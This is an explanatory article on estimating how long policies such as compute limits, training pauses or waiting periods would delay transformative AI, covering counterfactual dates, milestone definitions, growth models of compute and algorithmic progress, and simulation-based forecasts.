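# Estimating how long a policy or campaign would delay transformative AI

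## What it means to delay transformative AI by a fixed period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI developers, including his own company, to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that the risk of something going seriously wrong could fall greatly if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). People on both sides of AI policy debates often claim that a law, a pause or a protest campaign would delay very powerful AI by some number of weeks, months or years.

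Legislators need an estimate of the delay to choose between policies. For example, *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, sets out four ways for the US government to slow AI development, from a temporary pause to a ceiling on the risk each company may run. These are hard to rank without some idea of how long a delay each would cause. Donors need the estimate to compare a campaign for slower AI with other uses of their money. It also helps people judge whether delay is right at all, since Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a delay that lowers the risk may postpone those cures.

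### Transformative AI and related terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would do:

- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
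- AI that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology made of AI that itself drives the transition.

Karnofsky said even this was far from precise. Three years later, Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

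Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence far exceeds humans at nearly all of it. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that both terms describe what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Karnofsky meant his term, transformative AI, to be the looser one. For example, an AI that sped up a few important sciences but was mediocre at everything else might transform the world without being AGI.

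The frontier is the most capable AI that any developer has at a given time. Two of the things that move it forward are compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI, run experiments on it and run the finished system. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes algorithmic progress as better algorithms that let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute. A law that caps compute does not directly stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so its effect depends on how much of the progress comes from each.

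### Two dates, at most one of them observable

The delay that an action causes is the difference between two dates:

$$\text{delay} = T_1 - T_0$$

Here $T_1$ is the date on which the world reaches some milestone with the action, and $T_0$ is the date on which it would have reached it without the action. We can observe only one of these dates, depending on whether the action is taken, so we can't measure the delay directly. If a government passes the law, for example, we will eventually observe $T_1$ but can only estimate $T_0$.

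A fictional scenario can specify a delay exactly because its writers choose both dates. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene, so the delay is exactly ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the essay as a plan to slow superintelligence so that the world is ready when it comes. As a plan, it has to rest on an estimate of what would happen without the intervention.

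Estimates of $T_0$ usually start from a forecast, but many forecasts need adjusting first. A forecaster who names a year for AGI may already have allowed for some chance that governments step in, and adding the effect of a law to that year would then count part of the effect twice. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026 are less prone to this problem. According to Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), the group expected AI that outperforms leading human AI researchers to arrive during 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. This condition makes the forecast an estimate of $T_0$, though not necessarily an accurate one.

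Comparing a slowed future with the present is also misleading when progress is speeding up. The think tank IFP points out that a deliberately "paced" form of automated AI research might still improve AI much faster than it improves today. Amodei likewise writes that progress under his own proposal will still seem fast. A policy could therefore delay a milestone by a year even while AI improved at a record rate. Conversely, if progress slows after a law comes into force, the cause may be a shortage of chips rather than the law.

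### One-off shifts and slower progress

If a government orders every developer to stop work for three months, and then lets them resume at exactly the old speed, every later milestone arrives three months late. If it instead lets them keep working but takes away some of their resources, so that everything takes one and a half times as long, the delay is longer for later milestones. The slowdown factor is how many times longer it takes to get from one milestone to the next. The invented figures below compare a slowdown factor of 1.5 with the three-month stop, both beginning in month 0.

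| Milestone | No restriction | Three-month stop | Slowdown factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 6 | month 9 (delay 3) | month 9 (delay 3) |
| B | month 12 | month 15 (delay 3) | month 18 (delay 6) |
| C | month 24 | month 27 (delay 3) | month 36 (delay 12) |

The two policies delay milestone A by the same amount, but one delays milestone C four times as much as the other. In general, a restriction with slowdown factor $s$ delays a milestone that was $t$ months away by $(s-1)\,t$ months, provided the restriction stays in force until the milestone is reached.

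When a restriction ends, the delay stops growing. If the restriction slows progress by a factor of 1.5 for twelve months, developers make only eight months' worth of progress and fall four months behind. If they then return to their old speed, every later milestone comes four months late. But they may have saved up compute or ideas in the meantime and make up some of the lost time.

Real proposals come in both kinds. The Indian Express contrasted Amodei's essay with the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, which puts his proposal closer to the right-hand column, where "a year or two" can only be true of a particular milestone.

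The table also assumes a constant slowdown factor, which is unrealistic for some policies. AI now does part of the work of AI research, and a rule restricting that use would slow progress more as the AI became better at it. The AI Futures Project projected that progress under such a rule would be faster than under a fixed limit on research compute at low levels of capability, and slower at high levels.

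The timing of a delay matters even when its total length is the same. Suppose two policies each delay superintelligence by twelve months, one entirely before AI can automate programming and the other entirely afterwards. The AI Futures Project would much prefer the later delay, because it thinks haste is more dangerous at that stage and because the smarter AI available by then could help with safety work. But it acknowledges one advantage of the earlier delay, which is that where security against theft is weak, competitors have less worth stealing while AI is less capable.

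### Naming the milestone

A slowdown can delay some milestones a good deal and others hardly at all, so an estimate of delay is incomplete unless it names a milestone. This is easy to overlook because people use "timelines" for the time until many different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of them: the time until a system with particular capabilities exists, until AI has some effect in the physical world, until humans are out of the loop in AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI has visibly taken over, and until everyone is dead.

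The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" don't specify the milestone precisely enough. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both "very slippery" and suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but expect it to transform the real world much later. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the length of a similar gap. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. A law that kept AI out of hospitals and law firms might therefore delay transformative AI, under Karnofsky's short definition, by years without delaying AGI.

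Forecasters who build models have had to define their milestones more exactly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define the Automated Coder as an AI such that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their colleagues' later milestones are the Superhuman AI Researcher, which fully automates AI research, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. The estimated delay can depend on the milestone, so an advocate and an opponent of the same rule could cite different figures from one forecast. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a single proposed rule would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about three and a half to five months.

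Amodei's "critical levels of capability" is less precise than any of these. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) took his year or two as a target, modelled the delay to superintelligence, and concluded that his proposals would miss the target. But Amodei may have meant an earlier milestone, such as AI that can cause catastrophic damage through cyberattacks. A restriction that slows progress by a constant factor would delay an earlier milestone by less, so his proposals would then miss the target by more than their figure suggests.

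### Naming whose progress

A law usually restricts only some developers. In a hypothetical race without any restriction, the leading developer would reach a milestone in month 24 and its only rival in month 26. The frontier reaches the milestone when the faster developer does, which in this case is month 24.

If a restriction delays the leader by 1.5 months, the leader reaches transformative AI in month 25.5, still ahead of its rival, and the frontier is also delayed by 1.5 months. If the restriction delays the leader by four months, the leader arrives in month 28, two months after the rival, and the frontier is delayed by only two months. Restricting the leader further would put it further behind the rival without delaying the frontier any more. If the rival's date stays fixed, the delay to the frontier is the smaller of the leader's own delay and its initial lead.

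A statement that some policy "delays AI by four months" could refer to either figure. The AI Futures Project avoids this ambiguity by defining pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction, so that both the milestone and the territory must be named. More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies had the same difficulty in mind in their July 2026 open letter, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace "frontier-wide progress".

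The example's weak point is its assumption that the rival's date is fixed. Followers train their models on the outputs of better ones (distillation), copy published methods and sometimes steal unpublished ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI, and would be about thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not do this. So when the leader slows, the rival may slow too. Suppose that in the example each month of the leader's delay slows the rival by a quarter of a month. The four-month restriction then moves the rival from month 26 to month 27, and the frontier is three months late instead of two. If each month slows the rival by half a month, both arrive in month 28 and the frontier is delayed by the full four months. The delay a country or company can cause by acting alone therefore depends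 on both its lead and how much the rival relies on it. That reliance matters about as much as the lead and is harder to measure.

### Median shifts and expected delays

In all these examples, the arrival dates are known. In practice, a forecaster has a spread of possible dates and can describe an action's effect on that spread in more than one way.

The forecast in Astral Codex Ten gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Suppose a law starts in 2027, multiplies the remaining time to AGI by 1.5 and never lapses. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2034, seven years after the law starts, the law would delay it by three and a half years. If AGI would have arrived in 2045, the delay would be nine years. The median arrival date would move by three and a half years, from 2034 to the middle of 2037.

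The expected delay is the average of the delays over all the possible dates, each weighted by its probability. To work it out here one has to fill in what the forecast leaves blank. Split the possibilities into four equally likely groups:

- AGI has arrived by 2027, and the law is too late to delay it.
- It would arrive between 2027 and 2034, on average halfway through, and the average delay is 1.75 years.
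- It would arrive between 2034 and 2045, again halfway through on average, and the average delay is 6.25 years.
- It would arrive after 2045. If the average for this group is 2057, thirty years after the law begins, the average delay is 15 years.

The mean of the four is 5.75 years, well above the 3.5-year shift in the median. If the average of the last group were 2077, the expected delay would rise to 8.25 years, but the median shift would stay the same. The expected delay thus depends heavily on the part of the forecast that the forecaster knows least about. If there is any chance that AGI never arrives, the average has no definite value unless the estimator sets a cut-off year or counts only the cases in which AGI arrives. This is a good practical reason to report medians.

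However, a policy can delay AGI in some cases without changing the median arrival date. If the law lapsed in 2030 instead of being permanent, it would add a year to any arrival due before then and leave later arrivals unchanged. The median would stay at 2034, so the median shift would be zero. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the three years before the law lapsed, the expected delay would be a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. That average comes entirely from one-year delays in the cases where AI was coming soonest, so someone who thinks early arrivals are the most dangerous would value it highly.

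Modellers who use simulations often report another figure. They run the same imagined future with and without the policy, take the difference, repeat this for many futures and report the median difference. Lifland describes his estimates as medians across wide distributions. This kind of median describes a middling case, and it need not equal either the shift in the median date or the expected delay. The expected delay is the right figure for a donor who wants to multiply the delay by the value of a month, even if it is awkward to estimate. Using the median shift instead would give the law that lapses in 2030 a value of zero.

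## Growth models: what happens if computing power grows more slowly

Governments can count and restrict chips more easily than ideas, so many proposals for slowing AI target compute. To estimate how much delay one of these proposals would cause, we need a model of how AI progress depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker built one of the simplest in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They were considering a commercial slowdown, in which AI companies increase their spending more slowly, but the same formula would apply to a law that limited the growth of compute.

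Their milestones are time horizons. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled programmer an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

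### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues assume that time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with half the compute, $A$ has doubled.

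Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute too. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and $E$ is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much extra experiments help. Doubling experimental compute doubles the speed of improvement if $\lambda$ is 1, but raises it by only about 40% if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

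The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the percentage growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. If $\beta$ is 1, each time algorithms become twice as efficient, their growth rate halves unless experimental compute increases to compensate.

When experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects come into balance. If algorithms improve too fast for the compute available, ideas become harder to find and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, the growing compute speeds them up. Writing $g_A$ and $g_E$ for the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and experimental compute, the balance is at

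$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. If experimental compute doubled every year, algorithmic efficiency would then grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

One more quantity connects this to time horizons. Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g$, the time horizon grows at the rate

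$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

The 1 in the brackets is the direct contribution of larger training runs, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the contribution of better algorithms.

The next step uses the historical trends. Compute and time horizons each grew at a roughly constant rate between 2019 and 2025. If $\gamma$ had fallen as models got larger, steady growth in compute would have produced slower and slower growth in time horizons, which didn't happen. So $\gamma$ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, and halving one halves the other. A milestone two years away would then be four years away, which is a slowdown factor of 2. (These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving threefold growth a year leaves growth of about 1.7-fold.)

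The trends alone can't show that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Compute and time horizons both rose smoothly over the same years, and the graph would look much the same if algorithms had improved at a steady pace regardless of compute. The causal claim comes from the equation for algorithmic progress, in which experimental compute is the only input. Whitfill and colleagues left out researchers partly to keep the model simple. They also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Ordinary hiring therefore makes little difference to the result, though AI systems that do research might change it a lot.

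### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

Developers sometimes release a family of models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so $A$ is fixed within a family. If $\gamma$ is constant, a log-log graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for every family.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A single shared slope fitted the results well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

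The lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest one had less data than was ideal for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained a model to predict text equally well, which raised the R² to 0.949.

Their estimate of the slope is about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. From this slope, they calculated that algorithms must have improved about 3.5-fold a year to produce METR's results. That rate is close to an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, but their 95% confidence interval for it runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year, so the agreement is not strong evidence for the model.

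Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and its results suggest diminishing returns. It also measures only the effect of training compute. Comparing models that share the same algorithms can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic improvements, and with $\lambda/\beta$ at 0.95, nearly half of the growth in time horizons comes from algorithmic improvements.

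### The projected delays

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. After 2030, they held growth at its 2029–2030 rate.

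| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | about 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | about 7 years |

The delay is longer at 80% reliability than at 50% because AI reaches a one-month time horizon later at 80%. An AI's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the growth needed to reach one month at 80% happens after 2028, when compute grows slowly.

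Assuming diminishing returns makes the estimated delay much longer. Whitfill and colleagues fitted both a straight line and a slightly bent curve to the Llama and Qwen results. The two fit almost equally well, with R² values of 0.949 and 0.972, but the estimated delay for one-week tasks, a much nearer milestone than transformative AI, is two years with the line and seven with the curve.

These figures measure delay relative to a trend, but compute growth could slow even without a law. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using the result. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. That can't continue indefinitely, because a run that lasts too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and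 algorithms. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* gives May 2027 as the median date for when runs will reach this limit, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If compute growth would have slowed after 2028 anyway, a law that imposed the same slowdown would cause no delay. A regulator using the model would therefore have to compare the law with that slower path. Whitfill and colleagues published a web calculator that allows this, since users can enter any path for compute.

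### What has happened since

Time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. In the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year if time horizons double every seven months. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold a year, so compute would have had to grow about that fast too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's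 and Anthropic's stocks are growing faster than the industry's as a whole. Unless theirs were growing far faster, something besides compute sped up the growth in time horizons, perhaps new training methods or help from AI with the research itself. If that extra boost lasts, the model overstates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI.

Some forecasts of when AI will manage month-long tasks already look too late, at least for one kind of work. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tentatively estimated that by March 2026 publicly available models had a 50% time horizon of a month or more on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is about three years ahead of the old trend. But Redwood relied on demonstrations with specially built supporting software, so the figure isn't comparable with METR's measurements.

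In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. He found that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results would predict. The delay on METR's tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the delay in AI's ability to do a researcher's job.

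OpenAI's more recent plans don't yet show whether the slowdown will come. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027. That is rapid growth, but Whitfill and colleagues also modelled rapid growth until about 2028. The delays of four and seven years depend on how fast compute grows after that.

### Stopping growth in 2027 or in 2029

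The AI Futures Project has a more elaborate model, which includes human and AI labour as well as compute. One of its forecasters used the model, with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, to estimate what would happen if compute for training and experiments stopped growing. The first milestone in this run was the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding.

| When compute stops growing | Automated Coder | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |
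|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |

Stopping compute growth in 2027 delays the Automated Coder by about nine years, while stopping it in 2029 causes a delay of about one year. The difference is so large because developers keep the compute they already have and lose only what they would have added later, so the loss starts at zero and builds over time.

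Experimental compute has been growing about threefold a year. If that continued, a developer that stopped adding compute at the start of 2027 would have, by the start of 2030, only one twenty-seventh of what it would otherwise have had. If it stopped at the start of 2029, it would have a third. In the AI Futures Project's model, ten times as much experimental compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. The 27-fold shortfall would therefore reduce research effort by a factor of 3.7, and the threefold shortfall by a factor of only 1.5. (The forecasters expect growth to slow to about twofold a year by 2030, so both shortfalls would be a little smaller.)

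A simplified version of the calculation shows why the 2027 stop makes progress about four times slower. Experimental compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort, and human labour for the rest. Without new compute, the rate of algorithmic progress gradually falls towards 30% of what it would have been, and averages about half over the first twelve years. Training runs also stop getting larger, which removes the source of about half of all progress. The other half, from algorithms, continues at about half speed, so total progress runs at about a quarter of the rate it would have had, and the three years of progress between 2027 and 2030 take twelve.

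The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use also implies a gradual decline. If experimental compute stops growing when algorithmic efficiency is growing at the rate $g_0$, then $t$ years later the growth rate is

$$\frac{g_0}{1+\beta g_0 t}$$

With $\beta$ equal to 1 and algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, the growth rate falls to 44% of its old value after one year and 21% after three. Their rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute describes only the rate at which growth eventually settles, so it leaves out this period of decline. If compute stopped growing, the rule would put growth at zero immediately, so it suits a mild slowdown better than a freeze.

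The nine-year and one-year delays come from one set of parameters, and small changes in the forecast could alter them substantially. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to mid-2028. On that forecast, a stop at the start of 2029 would come too late to delay the Automated Coder, but it could still delay superintelligence. In the original run, the 2029 stop delays the Automated Coder by one year and superintelligence by nearly four, because progress between the two takes about three times as long.

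A legislator choosing between freezing compute growth and cutting existing compute would similarly have to consider when each would slow research. A cut, such as the tenfold reduction the AI Futures Project has also modelled, would do so from the first day.

### How far better algorithms depend on compute

In both models, algorithmic progress depends heavily on experimental compute. If researchers could find better algorithms just as quickly with far fewer chips, limits on compute would cause much shorter delays.

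In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had needed for past innovations. He listed 36 that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used to pretrain their Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models (pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text). For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations would have fallen within various compute caps.

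Even a cap as tight as the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The same was true of a cap of eight H100s, Nvidia chips that AI developers use by the thousand. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could confirm without training a whole model. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

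The count may understate how much compute researchers needed. Barnett could include only published experiments, not the failures that preceded them or, in many cases, the later work showing that an innovation still helped in larger models. He also had no data on methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. On the other hand, researchers who knew they had little compute would have used it more carefully and might have looked for different innovations.

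A fixed cap would also become stricter over time. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would use $10^{24}$ operations, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. It isn't clear how much of this compute researchers need, since some of the increase probably happened because they had more chips available.

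Another limitation is that Barnett gives every innovation equal weight. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that a few innovations matter far more than the rest, and that the most important ones help mainly at large scale. They started from an estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they removed or replaced one component of small models at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well.

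The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested made small models less than ten times more efficient in total. Adding other improvements from the published literature still left the total gain below a hundredfold. Multiplying the gains from individual tests implied a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but testing the changes together showed a gain of only 7.9-fold.

They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. Most didn't, but the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer did. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models, and it replaced the older LSTM after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of 77. Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the benefit of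 a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, and found that it grew with scale too.

Together, these improvements could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the better rule for dividing compute made up 88% of it. The main weakness is the extrapolation from small models. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, about 14,000 times as many. The 22,000-fold estimate is also uncertain, and one critic has argued that it may be ten times too high.

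Gundlach's results don't conflict with Barnett's, because they concern different uses of compute. Barnett asked how much compute researchers needed to discover an innovation, while Gundlach and colleagues asked how much a developer needs to benefit from it. The Transformer's inventors, for example, ran their experiments on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100, on Barnett's figures. They could therefore have invented it under a strict cap on experiments, but most of the benefit would have been lost if training runs had been strictly capped.

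The delay therefore depends on what a restriction limits. If Barnett is right, a limit on experiments alone might cause little delay. A limit on the size of training runs would deprive developers of both the extra compute and the algorithmic gains that appear only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the algorithmic progress that others have measured. That would support the link between compute growth and time horizons in Whitfill's model, though for a different reason.

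Many estimates of algorithmic progress assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so they can't show whether the savings depend on scale. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption. The paper acknowledges that gains might be larger with larger compute budgets, but leaves a direct test to future work.

Another explanation, if correct, would make a long delay from a compute limit less likely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms mostly helped at large scale, but suggests that this may be because developers expected to have more compute each year, and so had good reason to look for methods that would work well on bigger machines. Under a lasting limit, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well on small ones, though we can't tell from history how many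 they would find.

### If AI could improve itself without more chips

Whitfill and colleagues say their model excludes a software-only singularity (or software-only intelligence explosion), in which AI systems find better algorithms, these produce more or better AI researchers, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. Labour isn't an input to their equation, so in the model more capable AI can't speed up algorithmic progress, and progress always slows if experimental compute stops growing. They therefore regard their forecasts as valid only if compute is the bottleneck, or until an explosion begins.

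The version of their model that includes labour gives a rough idea of what an explosion would require. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of labour relative to compute in producing new ideas. Suppose AI does all the research, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers. With experimental compute fixed, progress then accelerates if

$$\alpha\,\frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

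For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.67 for $\alpha$. Multiplying by 0.95 gives about 0.64, so progress would slow. But better algorithms might also make each AI researcher more skilled. If every doubling of efficiency roughly tripled the amount of useful research labour, the condition for an explosion would be met. The estimates also come from a period when humans did most of the research, so they may not apply once AI does.

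Other models include this feedback. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate what share of them AI can do as effective compute increases. That share and the amount of compute then help determine how fast software improves.

In the AI Futures Project's model, more coding labour can increase research effort by at most 15-fold before experimental compute becomes the limit. Improvement in AI's research judgement could still lead to an explosion, and with Lifland's parameters, the chance of that is 38%. The AI Futures Project later took into account that developers must train a model before they benefit from better software, which lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, training compute is a further limit, because AI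 researchers might discover excellent algorithms that need more of it than anyone has.

Recent evidence suggests that AI labour already matters. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. This is hard to reconcile with an equation that leaves out AI labour, but it doesn't show that progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't examine the part most relevant to a compute limit.

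An explosion before 2028 would make Whitfill's projected delays largely irrelevant, because it would come before the projected slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth. An earlier limit on compute could still postpone the explosion. If a limit with a slowdown factor of 2 began two years before the explosion was due, the explosion would begin two years late. If compute no longer constrained progress after that, later milestones would also come about two years late, including those that would be delayed by five or ten years in a model without an explosion.

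But AIs that do research run on chips and need chips for their experiments, so compute could still constrain them. In the AI Futures Project's model run where compute growth stops in 2029, AI already does the coding when the slowest stretch begins, but getting from there to superintelligence still takes four years instead of 1.3.

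## Models of particular policies: waiting periods, training pauses and compute cuts

A bill would probably forbid a specific activity rather than set a growth rate for compute. For example, it might forbid using a new model for research in its first two months, or starting a large training run before a certain date. To estimate the delay from such a rule, a modeller needs a simulation that includes the restricted activity.

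The AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, is detailed enough to simulate particular policies. It first extrapolates METR's time horizons until AI can do all of a company's coding, adjusting for changes in compute, labour and help from AI itself. It then simulates how AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. After that, AI improves itself without human researchers. Forecasters call the period from automated coding to superintelligence "takeoff". To simulate a policy, a modeller changes one of the inputs, such as how much compute goes to experiments or which AI does the research.

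### Running the same future twice

The simulation needs a value for each parameter, such as how fast compute will grow or how much a better model speeds up research. Nobody knows these values, so the modeller draws a set at random from the plausible ranges, runs the simulation and notes when it reaches the milestone. The modeller then runs it again with the same values, adding only the policy, and subtracts the first date from the second. Repeating this for thousands of sets gives a distribution of delays.

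Three invented sets show what the results might look like for a waiting period:

| Parameters drawn | Without the policy | With the policy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research a great deal | March 2028 | June 2028 | 3 months |
| AI speeds up research somewhat | May 2032 | July 2032 | 2 months |
| AI speeds up research very little | January 2051 | February 2051 | 1 month |

The arrival dates are spread over more than twenty years, but the delays differ by only two months. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether a train journey takes two hours or five can still be fairly sure that an extra ten-minute stop will add about ten minutes. The real forecasts are even more spread out than the invented ones. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not do so until after 2085. A forecaster can consistently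 hold that view and estimate a delay in weeks.

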